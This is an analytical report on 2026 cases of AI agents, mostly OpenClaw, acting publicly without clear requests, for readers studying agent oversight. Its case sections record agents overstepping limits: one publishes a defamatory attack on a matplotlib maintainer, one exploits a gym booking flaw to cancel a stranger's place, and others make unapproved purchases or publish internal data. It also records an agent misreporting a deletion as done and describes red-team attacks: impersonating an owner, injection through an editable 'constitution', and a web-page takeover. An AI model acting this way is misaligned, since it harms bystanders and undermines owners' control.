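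For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, a separate identity for software with its own fine-grained permissions, over either kind of personal token. An app would suit an always-on agent that works on its owner's projects. It would be less useful for contributing to other people's projects, because they have to install the app before it can change their code.

### Agents that acquire access themselves

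Some agents have helped to create their own accounts. Bau Lab's web page says that when its agents needed email, they installed Hydroxide, a program that connects ordinary mail software to Proton Mail, and started sending messages. "Nobody told them how," it adds. *Agents of Chaos*, the paper about the same agents, describes a much less independent process, in which the researchers encouraged the agents to set up Proton Mail accounts and the agents needed significant human help to do so.

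According to the paper, the researchers first spent considerable time giving Ash a working browser, with a second AI assistant guiding them through the permissions. Ash searched for email providers and, with the researchers, chose Proton Mail, but it could not complete the registration, so they stepped in. It then failed to log in because its browser tool was incompatible with Proton's website. The researchers and the second assistant looked for command-line mail programs and adapted the setup until it worked. Ash's first email reached them the next day.

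The two accounts may partly describe different agents. According to the paper, an agent also occasionally solved such a problem alone, and in one case completed a full email setup after hours of research and repeated fixes. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from early 2026, and current models would probably need less help. But a person had suggested the goal, so these cases are much stronger evidence that agents can obtain access than that they will seek it unprompted.

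The same caution applies to the lab's agent Mira, whose introduction on the web page mentions "cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told me to stop". According to the paper, the researchers gave the agents the names of lab members and told them to send each one a greeting. If Mira's emails were part of that exercise, the researchers had requested at least the first round.

Renewing access seems to have needed less prompting. Bau Lab reports that when the email bridge crashed, the agents logged in again and updated their configuration at 3 AM without being asked. The repair was useful and probably what their owners wanted. But it means an owner can't rely on a broken or expired session to keep out an agent that still has the password. To end its access, the owner has to change the password or cancel the login with the provider.

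Access to one account can also give an agent access to others. Many websites confirm new registrations and reset forgotten passwords by email, so an agent with a mailbox can often complete both. An agent that controls the owner's browser could in principle go to GitHub's settings and create a token with no expiry date, although GitHub might ask for the password again. That token would keep working after the owner signed out of the browser. Owners who approve one login should therefore consider which other logins the agent could get with it.

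### What security analyses of OpenClaw found

Security researchers mostly study attackers who steal credentials or take control of an agent. But an agent that nobody has attacked can also use the excess permissions they describe.

Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026. The program typically ran with the same privileges as the person logged in to the computer, and its main session ran outside a sandbox by default. They argue that this broad access is an intrinsic result of the agent's ability to act as its user. They distinguish it from ordinary bugs that a patch can fix, such as CVE-2026-25253, which let an attacker run code on an owner's machine after a single click.

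OpenClaw had many ways to restrict access, including lists of permitted tools and contacts. But owners could set these restrictions for the whole installation or for a single agent, session or tool, and complex rules determined which setting took precedence. Eykholt and colleagues warn that an owner could easily write a valid policy that didn't match what they wanted, and that an automated audit would not detect the mismatch.

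Attack tests suggest that the risk to credentials depends heavily on the model and the software around it. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five related products. Attempts to access credentials succeeded 29% of the time against OpenClaw running Kimi K2.5, and 86% of the time against Tencent's QClaw running Claude Sonnet 4. The two systems differ in both model and software, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. The exact figures are two-sevenths and six-sevenths, which suggests that the category had few tests, perhaps 7 or 14.

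An attacker may not need to steal a credential. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) cites a finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent on the owner's machine during ordinary browsing. The attacker could then direct an agent that was already logged in, and the email provider or GitHub would receive the usual valid token.

OpenClaw has since tightened some of this, and its release of 31 August 2026 gave owners more control over where an agent's credentials can go. The broader situation found in February had changed less. Sandboxing and the approval gate for shell commands were both still off by default in late August, so a new agent on its owner's everyday computer could probably still use most of the logins it found there.

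## The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer, traced step by step

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the plotting library matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down because he had set the task aside for human newcomers. The agent, which had its own GitHub account, then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh's character. Its owner says nobody asked for the post.

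The owner is anonymous, and no full logs of the agent's work are public. The evidence comes mainly from the agent's blog, its activity on GitHub and Shambaugh's series of posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which includes a long statement from the owner.

### What the owner set up

According to that statement, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept it from accessing the owner's personal data. The owner switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. As a result, outsiders don't know which model wrote the attack.

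The agent's general job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. The owner had it create scheduled reminders to check GitHub for mentions, look for projects, write code and respond to issues. The agent managed these reminders itself, so the owner did not choose when each turn ran.

The owner also told the agent to build a website and "blog frequently" about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub. The owner wanted to read the blog instead of getting messages. This turned the agent's progress reports into public actions, and the owner would see each report only after it was published, too late to decide whether to keep it private.

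Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) counts 26 blog posts by the agent between 8 and 12 February, or about five a day.

The owner's messages to the agent were typically five to ten words long. The agent reported at least some of the comments on its pull requests to the owner, who usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

### The pull request

Shambaugh had found a place where matplotlib could combine arrays of numbers faster, measured the gain and described the fix in a public issue. He says this took longer than making the change would have. He left the change for a new programmer, who could learn how to contribute by making it, and the issue was labeled "Good first issue".

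The agent described its first attempt in a blog post dated 10 February, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026). It wrote a script that replaced all 52 uses of NumPy's `column_stack` function across 20 files. The automated tests failed almost immediately. `column_stack` can join a one-dimensional array to a two-dimensional one by treating the first as a column, while the replacement needs arrays with compatible shapes. The agent reduced the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed.

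This post is the kind the owner seems to have wanted on the blog. The agent reported its work, admitted that it should have tested the code before submitting it, and planned to wait for a review. Soon afterwards, the agent published the attack on the same website.

Shambaugh closed the pull request with a comment that the issue was "intended for human contributors". Matplotlib's policy also required a person who understood any new code to be involved in submitting it. The agent had measured a 36% reduction in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. The maintainers later decided that this gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have merged the change no matter who had submitted it.

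### The attack and the apology

The agent published a log of what it did next, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It used GitHub's command-line tool, gh, to look up Shambaugh's profile and search his contributions to matplotlib. It found at least seven accepted performance improvements. One of them produced a 25% speedup, and the agent concluded that Shambaugh was a hypocrite for rejecting the agent's 36% speedup.

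It then wrote the post, saved it in the website's repository and pushed it to GitHub, which published it. The agent linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request, but the address was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted another. In the version that Willison (2026) quotes, the agent told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder."

According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's first post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the attack presented invented details as fact. The agent attributed the rejection to insecurity and fear of competition, and called it discrimination. It also searched the wider internet for personal information about Shambaugh and used it in its argument.

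The log ended with a list of next steps: watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers and document future incidents. It also listed lessons, including "Fight back". OpenClaw's default instructions encourage an agent to record lessons in its own files. If the agent had saved this one there, it could have shaped many later turns, but there is no evidence that it did. Shambaugh reports no further attacks.

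The agent soon apologised in *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. According to Longterm Wiki's copy, it wrote that its response had been "personal and unfair" and that it should have asked for clarification. It promised to read projects' policies before contributing and to keep its replies focused on the work.

The owner may have prompted the apology. When the agent reported the negative reaction to its comment, the owner replied, "you should act more professional", but no public record shows whether that message came before the apology. After apologizing, the agent kept submitting code to other projects and writing about it.

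### When it happened

Secondary accounts give different timings, so the best guide is Shambaugh's reconstruction from GitHub activity, which used a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann. Shambaugh found that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours after this activity began.

The Tuesday was 10 February. If "evening" means between 18:00 and midnight, the agent published the attack between 02:00 and 08:00 on Wednesday, in whatever time zone Shambaugh used.

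| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 31 January | Someone creates the agent's GitHub account |
| 8 February | The agent's website gets its first posts |
| 10 February, evening | The 59-hour stretch begins, and the agent opens the pull request during it |
| 11 February | The agent publishes the attack, about eight hours into the stretch; its log and apology carry the same date |
| 12 February | Shambaugh publishes his first response |
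| 13 February, morning | The 59-hour stretch ends |
| About 17 February | The owner comes forward anonymously |

Longterm Wiki puts the attack 30 to 40 minutes after Shambaugh closed the pull request. The agent wrote that only two hours passed between submitting the code and the public fight. Both could be true. From Shambaugh's figures, we can tell only that the whole sequence took at most about eight hours, because the agent opened the pull request during the 59-hour stretch and published the attack eight hours into it.

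A half-hour gap could mean that the agent checked for mentions on a timer or that it was still in the middle of a long turn, and it is impossible to tell which without the transcript.

The sources also disagree about what happened to the attack post. Longterm Wiki, in a page last updated on 13 February, reports that someone removed or renamed it after the apology. Shambaugh, writing after the owner came forward, says it did not come down and takes this as evidence that the owner was not paying attention. His account is probably more reliable because it is later and he had followed the agent closely.

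### What each part of the setup contributed

With the reminders, the agent could notice the rejection without a message from its owner. Shambaugh had only meant to close a routine request, but his comment was outside text that reached a model already instructed to respond to issues.

The owner's general instructions covered much of what the agent did next. The owner had told it to blog about its work and document its engagement on GitHub, and a post about the closed pull request clearly fits those instructions. The instruction "You respond" covers the comment with the link almost as well.

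The orders did not mention researching a critic or attacking someone's character. The owner denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it went up. Between these two denials, the statement as Shambaugh quotes it contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The owner presumably left out a "not", which reverses the meaning of the sentence.

If the statement is otherwise accurate, the owner had given the agent a standing instruction to write publicly about its work, but nobody requested this particular post. The owner let the model decide the subject, the tone and whom to name.

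The owner's reply "Dont ask me" probably made the agent less likely to ask before posting. The owner said it about replies to comments, where asking every time would have been tedious. But a model that receives this answer repeatedly could easily apply it to blog posts too, especially if the exchange stays in its conversation history. The owner had also asked for the blog partly to avoid getting messages, so asking before each post would have seemed to go against two instructions.

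The GitHub login then let the agent carry everything out. Shambaugh notes that the code, the comments and the blog all went through the gh command line, so the agent needed no new service or password to move from fixing a library to attacking its maintainer. Because the website already existed, publishing the attack took one push, as the harmless post about the failed tests had.

### The persona file

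The owner also released the agent's SOUL.md. Its first lines describe the agent as important and "a scientific programming God". The table compares the file with OpenClaw's default. For the default, the wording in the first four rows comes from fragments Shambaugh quoted in February, and the caution in the last row comes from the July template.

| OpenClaw's default | MJ Rathbun's file |
| --- | --- |
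| "You're becoming someone" | "You're important", followed by the line about a programming God |
| "Have opinions" | "Have strong opinions", with an order to stop hedging |
| "Be resourceful before asking" | "Always figure it out first", and ask only when stuck |
| The file is the agent's "to evolve" | The same |
| No matching line among the fragments | "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" |
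| Be careful with anything public, and ask when in doubt before acting externally | No such caution |

The February default very likely contained the same caution as the July one. The agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook with the default file also had this caution. The closest equivalent in MJ Rathbun's file is a section called "The Only Real Rule", which forbids being an asshole and leaking private information but treats everything else as "fair game".

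The file's lack of caution may matter as much as its aggressive lines. An agent can have strong opinions and still show its owner a draft. This file encouraged the agent to push back but gave it no reason to check with its owner first, and the owner's short replies discouraged it from checking.

OpenClaw's personality guide includes a rewrite in which the agent deletes every rule that sounds corporate. A rewrite like that could explain both the swearing in the file and the lost caution, but nobody has established whether the owner used the one in the guide.

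The file only partly explains the attack. It doesn't mention retaliation, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary it is compared with the elaborate prompts people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent also ignored parts of the file. Its post ran to 1,100 words despite the instruction "Brevity is mandatory," and calling a volunteer insecure in public is hard to reconcile with the file's only real rule. Wilson and colleagues found that a combative persona made an agent disagree more often, so it is plausible that the file influenced this agent. But nobody has tested how the same agent responds to the same rejection with the default file, so the size of that influence is unknown.

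### Who wrote the aggressive lines

The owner claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" entered the file or who changed them. The owner suspects that the agent's early time on Moltbook caused its files to drift. This is possible, because the agent could edit the file.

The line about free speech is some evidence against this explanation. It contains the misspelling "1st ammendment", a kind of mistake language models seldom make unless they are copying someone, and Shambaugh thinks that this line and the one about the programming God sound distinctly human. The file also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change, so if the agent did rewrite it, either the agent ignored that instruction or the owner missed the message. Other lines do read like a model's work, and Shambaugh thinks the owner most likely wrote several lines and the agent added or edited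 others.

The Moltbook part of the theory is even weaker. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, agents saved false information from a replica of the site only when their user asked them to save something. The test covered memory files rather than persona files, but it doesn't support the idea that reading the site was enough.

An earlier copy of SOUL.md would probably settle much of this. Shambaugh asked for the file's history before the owner came forward, but the owner then supplied only one version. The agent published a matching version, without the last several lines, in a farewell post. The match is only modest support because the owner controlled the agent and could also post to its blog.

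### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its owner's direction or approval. He estimates a 20% chance that the owner ordered the attack or foresaw and approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI or prompted a model by hand in a chat.

Some of his evidence counts mainly against the last possibility. A person could hardly have worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, and the posts appeared too quickly for someone to have researched and written them by hand. They also read like a model's writing, while the owner's statement has spelling errors and a more wandering style. But all of this would look the same if the agent had run by itself for those 59 hours except for a single message from the owner telling it to hit back.

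Shambaugh says the human explanation should be taken seriously, citing a Tsinghua University estimate that people were behind about 54% of Moltbook activity. But the 54% is Li's figure for accounts with irregular timing, and MJ Rathbun's activity was regular.

The evidence on whether the agent acted alone or followed an order is weaker. Shambaugh points out that the agent apologised and did not attack anyone else, which would be odd if the owner had wanted to cause trouble. There was also little reason to expect the post to become famous. The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that its owner had not given it guidance about arguments until after the incident.

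That comment is poor evidence. In the same period, the agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advised readers not to put much weight on it. The comment also conflicts with the owner's statement. The agent wrote that it had been told to "work out issues with maintainers" and not to waste tokens arguing, while the owner claims to have said nothing about the negative feedback except that the agent should act more professionally. Either the owner gave more direction than they admit, or the agent made some of it up.

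On the other side, the owner has an interest in appearing uninvolved, can't be identified, and waited six days to come forward. The owner could also have sent the agent instructions at any time. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading on Hacker News, so profit is a possible motive for a stunt, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists more likely created it.

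Other observers were cautious from the start. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted that an owner could easily prompt one to do it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and warned that people were overhyping such agents.

Shambaugh's ordering of the three possibilities seems right, but the numbers are one person's judgement. The further claim that nobody told the agent to do this depends heavily on the word of its owner, who has reason to minimise their part.

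### What the case supports under each account

| Conclusion about the design | The agent acted alone | The owner directed it | A person posed as an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timed turns and broad orders can lead to an attack that nobody requested | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| A stored login lets an agent research, write and publish an attack in one sequence | Supported | Supported | Not supported |
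| A combative persona file makes such an attack more likely | Plausible but untested | Little support | Not supported |
| An agent's edits to its own persona can contribute | Supported only if it wrote the relevant lines | Little support | Not supported |
| A separate account can hide the owner from the person harmed | Supported | Supported | The account still hides a person |

If the owner directed the attack, the agent was following a specific request, and the attack doesn't count as an unprompted action. An approval gate would have been useless in that case, because the owner would have approved a post they wanted. If the agent acted alone, a gate would have held the post until the owner approved it, although an owner who writes "dont ask me" might well have done so without reading it.

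Shambaugh argues that the wider lesson would hardly change if the owner had ordered the attack, because the agent was still willing to carry it out. He thinks ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. One reader objected under his second post that the owner may not have asked for an attack. A request for an emotional response to discrimination might have produced much the same text, and an ordinary chatbot might well have agreed to write it. In that case, the agent would differ from a chatbot in having done the research and publishing itself instead of leaving them to its user.

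The agent's owner was hard to find, however the attack came about. Because the agent used its own accounts, Shambaugh had nobody else to complain to. According to Longterm Wiki, *The Register* wrote to the agent's email address and got no answer. Shambaugh had to publicly ask the owner to get in touch, and the AI Incident Database lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner eventually apologised "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh. The owner did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The agent was no longer active on GitHub by the time he published the owner's statement.

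## Other recorded cases and a live laboratory test

The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer left a long public trail of code, comments and blog posts. For most other cases from 2026, the evidence is an interview with the owner or an email that somebody received. These cases are still useful because they involve other kinds of accounts and instructions, and several of the owners have explained what they asked their agents to do.

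### An agent with access to iMessage

At the end of January, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set OpenClaw to compile a news digest and send it to his inbox at 5:30 every morning. He then gave the agent access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts.

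The only instruction in Boyd's account was for the digest, which didn't involve texting anyone else. The cause of the messages is unknown, but their number suggests a loop or misdirected replies more than hundreds of separate decisions to write to people. OpenClaw's default in January was to send heartbeat replies to the last conversation used, which could have misdirected them, but no evidence links that setting to Boyd's case.

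Some of the 500 messages went to Boyd himself, so not all of them were public actions, and he doesn't say how many strangers his agent messaged. With the strangers, the missing human step was confirming the first message to each new recipient.

In the longer text reprinted in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), Steinberger replied that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines, and that the project was meant for technically skilled people. Boyd writes software for a living and later patched OpenClaw's code himself, so lack of skill is a poor explanation here.

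### A dating profile on MoltMatch

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do, so he told his agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. He later found it screening potential dates for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents flirt on their owners' behalf. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP story, quotes the profile the agent wrote, which described Luo as someone who would build you a custom AI tool and then take you on a midnight ride. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was.

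MoltMatch is a platform, so Luo's instruction, read literally, covered joining it. Most people would see a large difference between opening a forum account for someone and advertising them as a partner, but the instruction made no such distinction. The agent filled in what Luo hadn't specified, including a description of his character, and published it under his name. Luo could have caught the problem if the agent had shown him a list of sites before joining them, or the profile before publishing it.

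### The agent that argued with Wikipedia's editors

In the first week of March, an OpenClaw agent running a Claude model began editing Wikipedia articles on AI safety and forecasting under the account name TomWikiAssist. It also created several new articles. On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated. The agent admitted it was an AI and added a notice to its user page. One editor then posted a string of characters designed to make Claude models stop. The agent stopped posting, and another editor blocked the account. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of the case.

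Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked it asked what the account had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page, and the agent answered at length a day later, naming its owner. An editor posted the stop string again, this time without effect. The agent then complained on the talk page, accusing the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", of harassment for using the string, and of attacking a private individual by asking who ran the account. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked uninvolved editors to do so. Wikipedia's editors then took away its access to the talk page too.

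On 12 March, the agent published *The Interrogation*, a post about the episode, on its GitHub-hosted blog (TomWikiAssist, 2026). The post called the block fair but objected to the questions about who was behind the account, and it left out the complaint. The agent also posted about the episode on Moltbook.

The agent's owner was Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial software firm. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) relays what he told 404 Media: he had set the agent on Wikipedia because important material was missing, and he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. The agent's actions therefore fall into different grades of prompting:

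- The edits came under a standing instruction. The agent chose the subjects, and 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes it listing Long Bets, Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight.
- The blog post may have been a specific request, if Jacobs did suggest it.
- The complaint seems to fall under neither. Nobody has reported a request for it, and an order to add missing material to an encyclopedia doesn't cover accusing an editor of harassment.

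The complaint is therefore better evidence of an agent starting an argument than the blog post, which attracted most of the press coverage. But Jacobs may have been following events more closely than this suggests. One editor looked through the agent's public code on GitHub and found evidence that its operator had changed it during the dispute, between the two uses of the stop string.

The agent's own version isn't reliable enough to settle this. It wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected, but The Wikipedian reports that the account started editing the same week volunteers flagged it.

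Wikipedia requires approval for bots, and neither Jacobs nor the agent had obtained it. No one reviewed the edits before they appeared. The agent did wait 48 hours before publishing the blog post, following a rule of its own, according to Malwarebytes. Such a delay gives an owner time to intervene only if the owner knows that a draft is waiting.

### Emails to researchers

Late in February, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin received an email with the subject line "A note from an unusual reader". The sender described itself as a Claude Sonnet model running as an autonomous agent with a memory. It discussed Shevlin's recent paper on whether AI models can detect that they lack consciousness, and related the paper to its own situation.

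At first, nothing confirmed that an agent had sent the email. flyingpenguin's *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell’s Teapot to His Inbox* criticised the press for spreading the story anyway. About a month later, Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford, came forward as the agent's builder. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, Yue had written it in 306 lines of code, without OpenClaw. He gave it a memory, web access and a limited credit balance, and his instructions left it to choose its own activities and identity. Two other researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, also got emails from it.

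The subject of the emails is less surprising given how other agents have behaved. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs in which agents on six models were given no task. Some agents produced one project after another, some studied their own thinking, and others theorised about their own nature. Certain models followed the same pattern every time. Yue's wording probably pushed in the same direction, since an agent told to work out who it will become has an obvious reason to read philosophy, and an email account then let it write to the philosopher.

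Yue's case is hard to grade. His instruction didn't name email or any other kind of act, so it doesn't count as covering the messages. But he had deliberately left every choice to the agent, so he had little reason to object to the one it made. He could have asked to see outgoing messages first, although that would have changed the experiment. Shevlin replied, but the agent couldn't read his reply, perhaps because of an error. After Shevlin posted about the email online, other agents saw the post and wrote to him with their own questions.

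Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* relays a New York Times report about a later email of this kind. A couple of months after Cameron Berg published a paper on language models' reports of subjective experience, an agent called Isabella Cognita, running on Claude Opus 5, emailed him to offer its own viewpoint for his research. We can't grade this case without knowing what the agent's owner had told it to do.

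An agent that emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier in September 2026 gave more detail about its origins. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent, which controlled a server and a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and had 24 hours to bring the balance to $10. It listed three rules: don't borrow the operator's identity, don't forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never claim to be human to someone who sincerely asks. It had set up its own mail server to send the email.

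If that description is accurate, the owner had thought about honesty and impersonation but set no rule about whom the agent could contact. With a $10 target and a time limit, the agent had a reason to write to strangers quickly. The ban on borrowing the owner's identity would also have ruled out using the owner's email account, but an agent with full control of a server could create its own account. Schneier can vouch for the email itself, but the email is the only source for the details of the setup.

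Agents were also sending unsolicited emails before OpenClaw became popular. In December 2025, an agent from AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, sent a well-meant email to the programmer Rob Pike. The agent was not anyone's personal assistant. Hawking describes Pike's furious reaction in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*.

### Tasks that agents took too far

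In August 2026, the Australian press reported that a man's agent had tampered with a gym's booking system. Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, identifies it as an OpenClaw agent. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the man wanted a place in a sold-out class, and the agent exploited a security flaw to reserve classes for him months further ahead than the gym normally allowed. When he then wanted a better position on a waitlist, the agent found that the system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

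This case differs from the others because the man made a request. His message started the turn, so the agent needed neither a timer nor a vague standing order. He chose the goal but not the method. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), noted that he hadn't explicitly approved the removal and that the agent couldn't reverse it. The agency classed the behaviour as specification gaming, or achieving the stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

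The agent did not ask the man whether it should cancel a stranger's place to move him up the waitlist. Asking only "Shall I move you up the waitlist?" would not have been enough, because he had just asked for that and would naturally have said yes without learning that someone else would lose their place.

Agents can also commit money without approval. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent* describes a networking event that seven agents organised under the supervision of three people. One of them, an OpenClaw agent called Gaskell, emailed several reporters with the same "exclusive". Another agent placed a catering order for £1,426 without approval and lost its email access afterwards. Organising an event normally involves publicity and food, so the task probably covered these kinds of action, but it evidently didn't specify how much an agent could spend.

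In another case, an agent published something its owner probably had no right to share. Lukasz Olejnik runs ClawdINT, a public site where agents post assessments of current events. In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, he describes an OpenClaw agent on the site that apparently also had access to a cybersecurity firm's internal threat intelligence. It wrote a good assessment from that material, credited the source correctly and published it. Someone from the organisation behind the internal platform asked Olejnik to remove the post, and he did. The agent's job was to publish assessments, so a standing instruction covered the post, but nobody had checked whether the agent was allowed to publish everything it could read.

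### Six agents and twenty testers

Press reports rarely include the whole conversation that led to an agent's action. A live test by Northeastern University's Bau Lab and its collaborators is more informative because the researchers were present for much of what happened and published chat logs and session transcripts. According to the website for *Agents of Chaos*, six OpenClaw agents went live on 2 February 2026, and the study ended on 17 February. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents during those two weeks, some making ordinary requests and others trying to break them.

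Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, a Proton Mail account, access to the chat service Discord, and scheduled jobs. They could run any shell command, some with administrator rights, and edit their own instructions. No one had to approve individual actions.

Testers deliberately provoked the most alarming outbound messages. In one test, held after the main two weeks, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash and described a made-up emergency involving a dangerous man. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to get other agents to write about the man on Moltbook. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and some people who weren't on it, and within minutes several people had written to her about the warning. Ash also tried to post on Moltbook but couldn't, because its account was suspended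 for an unrelated reason.

As far as Ash could tell, its owner had asked for the email. Ash's mistake was to accept a false identity and repeat a serious accusation without checking it. A rule to ask the owner first would have helped only if Ash had asked through a channel the impostor didn't control.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the text. The researcher added "holidays" with special rules, one of which let agents send professional emails on request without permission. On another, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, so it sent one of them a manipulative email. As with Moltbook's remote check-in file, the weakness was that someone else could change the instructions after the agent had accepted them.

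The agents refused some of these attempts. When a tester tried to get an agent to publish a fake system announcement containing hidden commands for other agents on Moltbook, the agent decoded the commands and refused. Ash also repeatedly refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Obvious attacks seem to have worked less well than requests with a plausible story, though the researchers ran too few trials to measure the difference.

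In one case, Ash made a misleading public claim after its real owner asked it to post. A tester had asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so after the tester confirmed the request twice, it wiped its local mail setup and reported success. Its owner could still see the email on Proton's website. The next day, the owner asked Ash to post a summary of the previous day, and Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work". The owner had requested the post but not its contents, which were wrong and revealed that the secret existed. A day later, the lab heard that another agent had put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

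The agents did much less on their own initiative. According to *Agents of Chaos*, people initiated most of the agents' actions, including the initial round of greeting emails. The researchers had expected agents to write themselves to-do lists and work through them on heartbeats, but the agents did this very rarely, if ever. They usually asked for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even after being told to act autonomously.

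There were some exceptions:

- The agents answered routine emails without asking and referred odd or suspicious ones to their owners.
- Ash sent the link to the manipulated constitution to another agent, Jarvis, though neither the document nor anyone on Discord had prompted it to.
- An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to another agent, Mira. It warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy.

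Doug's warning was unprompted and useful. It wasn't a public action, because Doug and Mira had the same owner, but requiring approval for every message would have delayed it too.

According to Claw Times's summary of a WIRED article, the lab's head, David Bau, received urgent emails in which agents complained that nobody was paying attention to them. These emails may be the closest thing in the study to an unprompted complaint, but testers were putting the agents under pressure at the time, and an agent could easily write such an email in response. One agent also reportedly discussed taking its concerns to journalists, which falls well short of contacting them.

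The study is weak evidence about timers in particular. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade on about 10 February, which left roughly a week with working timers. Even if all six agents had woken every half hour during that week, they would have had only 6 × 7 × 48 = 2,016 wake-ups. With an independent 0.1% chance of an unrequested public act at each wake-up, the chance of seeing none at all would be

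0.999²⁰¹⁶ ≈ 13%

So a week without incidents wouldn't rule out a risk large enough to trouble most owners over a month or two. The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible, not how often they happen, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible.

### Why the recorded cases cannot give a rate

Estimating how often agents act publicly without a request takes two numbers that nobody has: how many agents are running, and what share of incidents become public. If each incident involves a different agent, then

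share of agents with an incident = reported cases / (share of incidents reported × agents running)

Suppose the press has reported ten cases and a million agents are running. If one incident in 100 becomes public, 0.1% of agents have had an incident; if one in 10,000 does, 10% have. Both reporting rates are hypothetical, and the ten reported cases are consistent with either.

The press tends to cover agents that do something strange, not those that quietly sort their owners' mail for six months. But some harmful incidents also go unrecorded. On 19 March, Wikipedia's editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and hidden its origin behind residential internet addresses. It stopped without explanation, so nobody knows what its owner wanted or whether it was an agent. A more careful agent might not have been noticed at all.

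Counting articles would make things worse, because many go back to the same source. ASD's notice on the gym case, for instance, cites a report by ABC News. Incident databases can also add errors. AFP found a MoltMatch profile that used photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and had never agreed to the profile. An academic told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake account with her photos. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, instead attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw. Anyone counting from that entry would record something a person probably did to deceive others as an agent's own act.

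Some stories have too little detail to count as cases. In one, an agent supposedly answered the insurer Lemonade without being asked. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The new liability surface of AI agents* mentions what is probably the same incident, though it doesn't name the insurer. In its account, an OpenClaw agent escalated a dispute and the insurer reopened an investigation. Without the owner's instructions or the email itself, there is no way to tell whether the agent exceeded its task or did it well.

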